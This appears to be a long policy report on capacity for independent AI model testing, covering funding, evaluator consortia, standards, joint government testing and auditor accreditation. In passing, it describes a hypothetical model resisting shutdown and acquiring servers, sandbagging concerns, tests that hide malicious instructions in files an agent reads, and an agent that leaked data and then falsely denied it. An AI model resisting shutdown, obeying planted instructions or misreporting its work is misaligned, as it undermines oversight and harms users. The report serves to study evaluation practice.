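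### When the shortage isn't money

A fund can raise $40 million much faster than the field can produce 114 skilled evaluators. If it pays one organisation to hire 20 people from another, the number of tests stays the same. Raising the salaries of all 100 evaluators in the budget from $195,200 to $503,000 would cost $31 million a year and add no tests by itself, though it might keep some evaluators from leaving for a developer.

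Training new evaluators increases testing capacity, but slowly. Suppose the fund hires 40 trainees, and each takes up a quarter of an experienced evaluator's 18 testing weeks in the first year. That uses 180 person-weeks, so the number of deep tests falls from 75 to 67. In the second year, with 140 trained evaluators, it rises to 105, or 66% of model-risk pairs. If the fund promised money for only one year, its support might end before the number of tests increased.

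METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR's main constraint was hiring excellent staff, and that fundraising limited hiring to some degree because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. More money has probably helped METR compete for staff since then, but it hasn't ended the shortage.

Funding helps less when developers restrict access. The Future of Life Institute (2026) notes that METR reported "limited access to information about the model" when it tested OpenAI's o3, and a setup that could not rule out sandbagging. Doubling METR's budget would not have changed either limitation. A common fund could require minimum terms, such as Charnock and colleagues' Access Level 1, and publish the names of developers that refused them. But if it then declined to test those developers' models, the least cooperative companies would escape scrutiny.

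Money can partly make up for a lack of time. Evaluators can build a test before they get access, so a fund could pay for the 10 person-weeks of building in advance, much as the AI Safety Fund paid for virology tests. A fund could also pay a team to stay on call for short access windows, since few evaluators can afford to keep ten people free for a release date that may move.

Legal deadlines make spare staff even more valuable. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework under which the US centre would have to test models before release, but developers could release them if the centre didn't finish in time. Such a rule protects the public only to the extent that the centre's staff can keep up with releases, and each evaluator the centre hired would let it finish more tests before the deadline.

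## Consortia of testers and industry testing bodies

A common fund can pay evaluators without organising their work. Evaluators could organise themselves by forming a joint team for a single engagement or running a standing forum that sets common rules. The AI industry could also set up its own testing or standards body.

### Joint teams

Few evaluators have the staff to test for every risk. When one organisation cannot cover them all, Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming a consortium. On a joint team, SecureBio might test whether a model can help with biological weapons, Irregular whether it can hack and Apollo Research whether it schemes.

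In the hypothetical budget, a joint team saves on recruitment, because nobody has to hire a virologist for a few weeks' work. It needs as much hands-on time as one large organisation would, 96 person-weeks per model, with four specialist groups each spending 24.

A consortium that splits testing among specialists may leave nobody responsible for the overall assessment. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging one part in isolation and applying the result to the whole. Suppose the hacking specialists find that a model can take over cloud accounts, but rate the risk as moderate because it rarely does so unprompted. The loss-of-control specialists find that it sometimes tries to avoid being shut down, but also rate that risk as moderate because it has nowhere else to run. Both ratings are defensible, but a model with both traits could get its own servers and keep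 running.

OpenAI's four embedded assessors already divide the work in a similar way, and none of them is assigned to judge the company's overall safety.

One remedy is for a lead evaluator to read all four reports and look for combinations. If that took 6 person-weeks per model, each full test would take 102 person-weeks, and the evaluators could fully test 17 models a year instead of 18, which seems a small loss.

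Secrecy makes the lead's job harder. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list leaks and the strain on company staff among the drawbacks of wider outside access, and a team from four organisations adds to both. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some of the auditors, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The lead, who is responsible for the whole, would have to be one of these auditors to avoid relying on other people's summaries.

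### The AI Evaluator Forum

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* invitation lists staff of METR, SecureBio, AVERI and the research organisation RAND among the speakers for the public launch in San Diego.

Its main product is AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a standard of about 19 pages dated December 4, 2025. It comes with a checklist for each evaluation. Among other conditions, it requires the tested company to have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. It also covers access and resources. SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, says it meets that part by testing model versions as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools, reasoning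 settings and safeguards.

Members began using the standard in 2026. METR applied it to its May report on four developers, and Transluce to an evaluation of how models behave on mental health. The forum's other main work that year was the September letter on embedded evaluators, which Transluce now says has more than 200 signatories. Besides access and editorial control, the AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine. This would exclude a consulting firm that earned large fees from helping a developer sell its models. The letter also calls for time-limited redactions and unfiltered contact between evaluators and company boards.

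Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has serious loopholes. The checklist question about employment covers jobs that staff hold at the tested company or its direct competitors during the evaluation, but not jobs they left the month before or offers they are considering. The journal PNAS, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. One evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic before Anthropic's stock market listing was in talks with the company about a job, but the answer to the checklist question was still "No". METR disclosed the talks publicly, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures, but a reader who relied on the checklist would not have learned of the talks.

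AEF-1 is also lenient about competitors. It requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire became an assessor at OpenAI in November 2026, though nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Still, American heart specialists follow a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

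A few more questions would easily close most of these gaps, but another criticism will be harder to answer. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement whose money helped many of the forum's members to grow. A rule about this year's employer does not address those ties, and a standard written and enforced by the same circle will not persuade people who distrust that circle.

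The forum could still add capacity if developers accepted one set of access terms. In the budget, evaluators spend 60% of their time on work other than testing, including negotiating access. If shared terms raised the share of time spent testing from 40% to 45%, evaluators would have 2,025 person-weeks a year for testing, enough for 84 deep tests instead of 75. For now, AEF-1 mostly binds the evaluators who adopt it, so developers can keep negotiating access case by case.

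### Rivals as testers

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models without third-party evaluators. Each company ran its own safety tests through the API, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published its findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at prioritizing a developer's standing instructions over a user's, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and got more wrong. Anthropic's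 report was more favorable to o3 than to some of Anthropic's own models, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the results.

Rival developers have resources that outside evaluators lack, including large research staffs, plenty of computing power and private tests that the company being tested has never seen. If each of the five largest developers ran one deep test a year on each of the other four, they would add 20 tests to the budget's 75 without using any outside evaluators.

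Testing between competing developers is limited in depth and independence. No developer will give a competitor its weights or explain its training methods, and each company knows its own models far better than the other's, so comparisons between the two are rough. Each has a commercial reason to find fault with the other's models, but also a reason to hold back, because the other company is about to publish findings on its models. Access can also be withdrawn. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms, although it said access for safety testing would continue.

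### The developers' industry body

In its August 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety work but can't replace it, since internal teams know their systems best. Developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply those assessors look. For a model far from any danger threshold, a targeted check of the developer's own tests may be enough. Models near or past a threshold might also need testing by outsiders who use their own methods.

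This is a sensible way to ration testers if the developer has correctly measured how far its model is from the threshold. A developer whose elicitation was poor would conclude that its model was far from danger and needed only the light check, when poor elicitation is a reason for more thorough outside testing.

The Frontier Model Forum concedes that without technical standards, different assessors' results are hard to compare. It has tried to influence those standards, for example in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), its response to a planned US standard on testing AI. It also announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. So the developers already have somewhere to agree on methods, but the forum's position gives it no power to hold back a member's model.

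### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry pays for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, wants the United States to set up a standards body on similar lines. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Most of the money would probably come from industry, and there would have to be enough of it to attract top staff and pay for large-scale testing. The process would work as follows:

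1. The body sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks and updates them regularly. A model that meets them is "Frontier-class", and any other model is exempt.
2. Developers of such models voluntarily share them for review up to 30 days before release. The tests cover hacking, biological threats and other high-risk areas, and may look for deception and attempts to get round safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories help with those that bear on national security.
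3. Once the assessment has proved reliable, passing it becomes a condition for deployment in the American market, wherever the model comes from and whether or not its weights are public.
4. If the danger is serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading laboratories.

The body Hassabis proposes would revise its tests perhaps every quarter and retire those that had become too easy for models. At first it would develop the tests in consultation with developers, so the companies would know a good deal about what their models would face. Later it would write its own tests and keep them hidden. Hassabis leaves open how many board seats the companies would get, how the body would set their contributions, and whether it would publish its results.

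The idea quickly attracted support, including from Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman (Fortune, 2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cite a Bloomberg report that within three days the White House was reviewing a proposal modeled on FINRA. Hassabis hoped the body would be running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The White House accord is weaker because each company hires its own auditor.

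A single testing body would make good use of shared tests. If it directed all 100 evaluators in the budget and rebuilt one test for each of the four risks every quarter, the tests would take 160 person-weeks a year to build. The other 1,640 would be enough for 117 runs at 14 person-weeks each, covering 73% of model-risk pairs instead of 47%.

But nobody would be left to check the body's work. If 20 of the evaluators stayed outside and built their own tests, they could do 15 a year while the body did 91. The total would fall from 117 to 106, provided none of the outsiders' tests repeated the body's. Losing 11 tests is probably worth it, because the outsiders could catch a flaw in a test the body was using on every model.

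### A finding that would delay a launch

Suppose a developer pays a fifth of its testers' budget and plans to release a model on day 30 of a review. On day 25, the testers find that the model can break into well-defended company networks unaided. The developer needs a week to fix its safeguards, and then five people need two weeks to rerun the test and read the transcripts, so the release slips to day 46. The 16-day delay is about as long as the average gap between Google DeepMind's releases this autumn, so it would cost the developer a good deal.

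When four groups test an AI system as a joint team and only the hacking specialists find a problem, the other three, who tested for different risks, could lose the next contract along with them. If the report needs everyone's agreement, those three can press for milder wording without saying anything false. If each group reports separately, the finding isn't softened, but the developer can point to three clean reports. The team would do better to agree before testing starts that any member may take a finding straight to the developer's board.

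The AI Evaluator Forum has no say over whether a developer launches a model. Its letter calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering result. Both would help an evaluator resist pressure from the developer. But the developer can still choose not to invite that evaluator back, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't remove this pressure. Other members could refuse to take the evaluator's place, but an agreement among competing firms to turn away a customer may raise problems under competition law.

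The 2025 exchange between rivals could not have delayed a launch, because all the models were already on sale. Before a release, a competitor would be the worst-placed tester to report a finding that delays the launch by 16 days, since it would profit from the delay.

While review by Hassabis's body is voluntary, a developer could receive the result and release the model on day 30 anyway. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns of the same weakness in embedded evaluation, which "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions. Once a pass is compulsory, the body could block the release, and if contributions were compulsory too, the developer couldn't threaten to stop paying. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases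 from the start.

When one of the five funders is delayed, the other four gain, so the delayed company will suspect the board of favouring its competitors and would need a quick appeal to someone outside the industry. A coordinated slowdown also carries a legal risk, because rivals who agree to hold back products can break competition law even when their motive is safety. Hassabis doesn't discuss this legal risk. Federal supervision might help, and Congress could write an exemption into the law that made the test compulsory, but a voluntary body would start without that exemption.

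If the finding concerned a training method that all five funders used, none of them would gain from a delay, and all would have reason to prefer a milder interpretation.

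## Joint testing by government institutes

Taxpayers fund government institutes, so a developer that dislikes a report has no fee to withhold. Institutes also keep their staff between releases and can draw on knowledge that private evaluators can't get. CAISI, for example, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, can test models in classified settings. It convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, whose national security specialists from several US agencies comment on its tests and may take part in them. According to NIST's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI models with some or all of the safeguards removed.

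CyberScoop reported in 2025 that OpenAI's work with the US centre had yielded insights about two new vulnerabilities. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release.

Institutes still depend on developers for access. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on goodwill, much as METR does. Governments may also each want to test the same models themselves, which would use up capacity without adding coverage.

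### Three degrees of coordination

Institutes can coordinate by testing the same model together, dividing the risks between them, or accepting each other's results (mutual recognition). If two institutes can each do four deep tests, each can examine one model for all four risks in the hypothetical budget.

If two institutes test the same model together for four risks, their eight tests cover only four model-risk pairs, but they can compare results. If they divide the risks, one might test two models for hacking and loss of control while the other tests both for weapons and manipulation. That covers eight pairs and lets each institute specialise, but neither tests either model for every risk. Under mutual recognition, each institute tests one model for all four risks and accepts the other's report as its own. That also covers eight pairs, but each institute has to trust tests it had no part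 in.

Mutual recognition matters more as more governments want assurance. If three governments each insisted on their own test of every model they cared about, the budget's 75 tests would cover 25 pairs, or 16%, compared with 75 pairs, or 47%, if they accepted each other's results.

So far, institutes have mostly tested the same models together.

### The international network's exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes formed in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

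In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot (a testing toolkit, not the Chinese AI company). The benchmarks were easy for the model, but the institutes mainly wanted to know whether their results would match.

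The three institutes initially got different scores for the same model on a set of school maths problems: 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States. The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how the software picked the answer out of the model's text and how much the model could write before it was cut off. After the fix, Singapore's score was 96.2%. The institutes gave no separate figure for the effect of using two platforms.

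On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the institutes' scores differed because the American team put more effort into its instructions. It refined them and asked the model to reason step by step, and the model scored 82.7. With basic instructions, the model scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in Britain's. Neither lower score was a mistake, but an institute that relied on Britain's result would have underestimated the model.

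In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led an exercise on whether models that follow safety rules in English also follow them in other languages. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025). The United States was not listed as a participant in this exercise or the next one. This exercise used one model as a judge, and the next used two so that evaluators could compare them.

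In July 2025, the same nine members tested AI agents in what was then the network's largest exercise. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks, mostly adapted from public benchmarks, with a few written by Kenya. Some tasks asked the agent to commit a crime. Others gave it a harmless job but hid a malicious instruction in a file it had to read, or left a password among the tweets it had to post. Singapore ran the tests on two models, and the institutes translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.

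The agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks, slightly more often than in the other languages overall. The best rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise on conversations, although the models and topics differed. The model judges disagreed with human annotators on 23% and 28% of tasks and were more lenient than the annotators in most languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* concludes that model judges can't yet reliably replace people in this kind of test.

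The UK led the other strand, on hacking. With Australia and the EU AI Office, it ran two open-source models on two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the limit on how much a model could read and write per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. The virtual machines had faults in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so these faults may have caused some of the failures.

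Findings about testing methods can go out of date quickly, as the one about token limits did. AISI warned at the time that more capable models might respond differently, and its later work found that raising the limit did change those models' measured ability.

### Singapore and Korea build the same test twice

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) provides the best evidence on whether institutes could accept each other's results. In this study, the Singaporean and Korean institutes each designed six scenarios in which an agent does routine office work and could leak private information without anyone attacking it. In one, the agent schedules a meeting with a supplier using notes that mention a possible lawsuit against that supplier.

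The institutes agreed on the scenarios and scoring criteria, but each built its own software and tool environment. Korea built on Inspect, and Singapore built in-house. Each institute ran the same three models ten times on each of the 12 scenarios, for a combined 720 runs. The table shows how often a model completed the whole task correctly without leaking anything it shouldn't have.

| Scenarios from | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
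|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 17% | 15% |
| Singapore | B | 58% | 35% |
| Singapore | C | 23% | 27% |
| Korea | A | 21% | 20% |
| Korea | B | 36% | 32% |
| Korea | C | 19% | 18% |

The two institutes' results differ by no more than five percentage points in five of the six comparisons, and both institutes rank the three models in the same order on each set of scenarios. This is encouraging for anyone trying to identify the safest model. The larger gap is for Model B on Singapore's scenarios. If a regulator set a pass mark of 50%, the model would pass when Singapore's institute tested it and fail when Korea's did.

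The institutes agreed that Model B was safe there. It met every safety criterion in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98% of Korea's. They disagreed on how often it finished the job, which probably depends more than safety does on the tools and simulated user each team built. On the Korean scenarios, they also disagreed on which model met the most correctness criteria.

Both institutes used the same model to play the user and to judge the transcripts. If that model missed a certain kind of leak, both institutes would have missed it, and their scores would still have agreed. People checked a 10% sample of the transcripts. In one run, an agent revealed a customer's internal risk flags and then falsely reported that it hadn't.

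### A new name and a narrower aim

In December 2025 the network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from theirs.

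Members have since written guidance but don't appear to have run a fourth network-wide exercise. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, they agreed that evaluators should state their objectives, report uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They left open what evaluators should prioritise and share, and how flexible report templates should be.

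The network completed its first guidance document around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and improving elicitation. France's institute separately advised evaluators with limited resources to work out which decision a test will inform, then start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something, much like the screening approach to triage. Neither document commits one government to rely on another's tests.

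### Britain and the United States

The US and British institutes, the two best known, once tested models together before release. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and planned to give them feedback, working closely with the British one. Late that year the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, re-established the US institute as CAISI in June 2025.

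In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. If each was a deep test of one risk, and all were done after the August 2024 agreements, they would have taken about 960 person-weeks, or about 11 people testing full-time over that period. The announcement doesn't give the length or depth of the tests, so the real effort could have been quite different.

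The clearest recent example of joint work is UK AISI and CAISI's test of the Chinese model Kimi K3. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in July 2026, after finishing it between the model's release on July 16 and the planned publication of its weights by July 27. According to AISI, they found that the model trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) still named the US centre as a partner in AISI's work.

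The relationship had already been through a crisis in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US agencies had reviewed them. The aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter explanation: "Because they’re American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that it was the second time in a month Anthropic had not submitted a model.

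The administration reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI had lost access for 17 days, which would leave 11 days of a four-week testing window. Making the institutes take turns would be worse. If an American review took 30 days and a British one then took four weeks, the developer would have to wait 58 days or release the model before Britain had finished.

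### What a repeated test is worth

If 15 of the budget's 75 tests repeat others, the evaluators cover 60 pairs, or 37.5%, instead of 47%. Repeats can still find dangers that the earlier tests missed. With a 6% chance of a hidden danger in each pair and tests that catch 80% of cases, a new test finds 0.048 dangers on average. Repeating a test finds one only if the danger exists, the earlier test missed it and the repeat catches it:

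0.06 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0096

That is a fifth as many. With 15 repeats, the evaluators would find about 3.0 dangers a year instead of 3.6. The true figure is probably lower, because a danger that one good team misses is often hard for another to find.

A repeat beats a new test when this is true:

chance of danger in the tested pair × share of dangers the earlier test missed > chance of danger in the untested pair

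Suppose an untested pair has a 6% chance of danger. If the earlier test of another pair missed 20% of dangers, repeating it is the better use of capacity only if that pair had more than a 30% chance of danger before the test. Few models are that worrying. If the earlier test missed 70%, a chance of about 9% would be enough. Institutes should therefore repeat a test when the model is among the most alarming or the earlier test looks badly run.

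Triage makes repeat tests more attractive. Once evaluators have tested every riskier pair, each with a 10% chance of danger, only pairs with a 2% chance remain. Repeating a test on a riskier pair is then worth as much as testing a safer pair for the first time, because there is a 2% chance (10% × 20%) that the riskier pair is dangerous and the first test missed it. The budget covers only 75 of the 80 riskier pairs, so evaluators would not quite reach this point.

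The 2024 exercise suggests a kind of replication that takes less staff time. The institutes found Singapore's error by comparing scores and explained it by reading each other's code and logs. If a partial check like this takes as long as a light test, 2.4 person-weeks, 15 checks take 36 person-weeks. That leaves enough time for 73 deep tests and 46% coverage. Partial checks would catch a truncated answer or a broken virtual machine, but not a danger the test wasn't designed to find.

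Replication also shows institutes how often their results agree, a benefit these calculations leave out. Institutes need to know this before they can sensibly accept each other's results. The Singapore and Korea study required both institutes to duplicate a good deal of work, but they now know that they tend to rank models alike and that their pass rates can differ by 23 points. A few more such studies would show which kinds of test are safe to accept from a partner.

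A second institute is also useful as a backup. UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its agents acted against real people, and resumed most of its work only around the start of October (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). If one institute did all the hacking tests in the invented budget, a six-week pause would leave about five of the year's 40 releases untested for hacking. A partner that could run the same tests would prevent that, without having to repeat every test to stay ready.

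### Why governments may not accept each other's results

Accepting a foreign test result means trusting the government behind it. CAISI's mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A European regulator might reasonably wonder how that affects a report that clears an American model. ABC News reported in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that critics feared its findings could be altered or muted. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre hired and fired a director within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months.

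Britain also has a stake in the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain's distance from both AI superpowers suits AISI to the role of honest broker, but the September episode showed that the US government can cut off AISI's supply of models. If that happened, a small country that relied on AISI's results would lose its evidence too.

Secrecy limits mutual recognition even between friendly governments. Tests built on classified weapons knowledge are one of the best reasons to have government institutes, but they are also the hardest to share. An institute in Nairobi or Singapore might receive only the conclusion that a model gives little help with weapons, with no way to check the method. Canada's institute has proposed being open about aims and methods while withholding dangerous datasets and jailbreaks. That would help partners judge how a test worked, but they still couldn't rerun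 it.

Few of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations have produced a public report, and the reports NIST lists are mostly on Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain systems performed. It had not stopped publishing entirely, since NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released that month. A partner without access to the unpublished reports would know much more about the centre's view of Chinese models than of American ones.

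Members also differ in skill. Only three of the nine participants ran the hacking tests in July 2025, and Singapore ran the main tests for the other strand. Australia drew on researchers from five outside organisations. Most of the others translated, annotated or analysed transcripts, useful work that doesn't show they could test a frontier model alone. Dividing four risks equally among ten members would give some tests to institutes that had never run one, but if the strongest three or four did all the testing, the others would have to accept results they couldn't easily challenge. Korea went from annotating in 2025 to building its own test environment in 2026, which suggests that joint work can reduce the gap.

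### Has joint testing saved any time?

No institute has publicly reported skipping a test because a partner had already done it, and the joint exercises were not designed to allow this. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes the main aim as improving methods rather than ranking models. The report doesn't name the models tested, so readers can't use its results to decide which ones to examine further.

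The exercises took a lot of work. The 2025 report lists 70 contributors. If each spent only two weeks on it, the total was 140 person-weeks, about as much as six deep tests. Institutes may get that time back through better methods and reusable tasks, but none has published an estimate. The Singapore and Korea study saved some effort because each institute designed six scenarios and used 12. But each had to build its own version of all 12 to see whether the results would match.

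Language is the one area where members already rely on each other's judgement. Singapore had no practical way to check every Kiswahili or Telugu label itself, so it provided guidance and left the annotation to partners with native speakers. Hiring native speakers for one exercise would have been slow and expensive.

Britain and the United States could extend this to dangerous abilities by starting with open-weight models, which they can test without a developer's permission. One institute would test a model such as Kimi K3 for hacking and the other for chemical weapons, and they would exchange full transcripts where secrecy allowed. They would save 24 person-weeks for each risk that only one of them tested, and a mistake would be less serious than with an unreleased model, because other evaluators could run the same test.

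## Accrediting commercial auditors

The accounting, consulting and security firms that already audit large companies employ far more people than all AI evaluators and government institutes combined. If some of those firms could test models, or at least check developers' claims, capacity might grow faster than by training specialists one at a time. Developers and the public would need a way to identify which firms can do this work. Accreditation is meant to provide one by having an oversight body formally recognize that an auditor is competent to do a defined kind of work.

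### Accreditation, certification and licensing

Accreditation is a judgement about the auditor, while certification is a judgement about the thing audited, such as an auditor's statement that a company's access controls meet a security standard. A licence is legal permission, so a firm that works without one breaks the law, while an unaccredited firm may only find it harder to win customers. Registration puts an auditor's name on a public list and may require no proof of skill.

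A California law of September 2026 allows only people on a new state registry to sell or conduct "covered" AI audits from January 2029. Registered auditors must pay a fee, supply information and follow rules on independence, but the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists no test of competence. Registration will therefore be legally required, like a licence, without showing that an auditor can do the work.

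Compliance audits also differ from tests of a model. A California Assembly committee analysis of a companion bill, SB 813, separated an audit of whether an AI system complies with state law from an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". If a developer's published safety framework promises that outsiders will test every model for hacking before release, a compliance auditor would look for the contract, the test report and the sign-off. The developer would pass even if the outsiders had only one week and a chat interface, because it would still have kept its promise.

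### State laws and bills

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, and the audit requirement takes effect in January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent third party each year to judge whether they have substantially complied with the law, including whether they have followed their own frameworks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

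Illinois does not appear to require accreditation. The engrossed text of its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version Pritzker signed, requires "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm with a few such contractors might qualify. The text also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that nobody had yet written generally accepted criteria for frontier AI. Developers may make auditors work on their premises and restrict note-taking, which protects secrets but slows the work.

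The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill that went to committee in July 2026, would add accreditation. Each year, a verifier would report on whether a large developer had followed its framework, where the framework was too vague to check, and whether the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk matched the findings. The verifier would publish the report's summary, so the developer would have less control over it than in Illinois. A state office would have to write accreditation rules by July 2028, and from January 2029 developers could hire only accredited verifiers.

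California's SB 813 is voluntary. It requires a state agency to set up a process for designating independent verification organisations by January 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Fathom, a non-profit that promotes such organisations, sponsored the law, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study licensing such organisations, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

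| Scheme | Status | The auditor's task | Approval the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from 2028 | Yearly compliance audit | None found in the engrossed text |
| California SB 813 | Law, process due by 2028 | Voluntary risk assessments | Designation by a state agency |
| California AB 1405 | Law, registry due by 2029 | "Covered" AI audits | Registration |
| New York A. 11636 | Bill in committee | Yearly compliance report | Accreditation from 2029 |
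| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments | Monitoring of model safety | None defined |

### Two designs for an accreditation system

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets outcomes that AI systems must achieve, licensed private organisations compete to verify them, and developers opt in to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. A government might require, for example, that a model give no meaningful help towards a biological weapon, and leave verifiers to work out how to check. This lets methods change as fast as models do, but the verifiers' choice of methods also determines how strict the requirement is.

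Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting individual auditors first. Auditors would show a baseline knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn specialty endorsements in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity, alignment or eliciting dangerous abilities. Organisations would earn accreditation through their credentialed staff and quality controls. Unaccredited people could still do limited technical work on an audit, which would let newcomers learn on the job. Specialty endorsements suit the shortage well, because a firm with strong hackers but no biologists could be approved for cybersecurity work.

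An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the system. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. It would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval, and it could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It might check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Brundage and colleagues want several governments to share the power to appoint board members, so that no single government has control. They also want significant representation on the board from outside the AI and auditing industries.

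### Federal proposals and the accord's deadline

The bills in Congress differ on who may evaluate AI models. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent verification organisations (licensed ones, in the July text of the FRONTIER Act), while the SAFE AI Act relies on government staff. OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's third-party reviews in September, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports.

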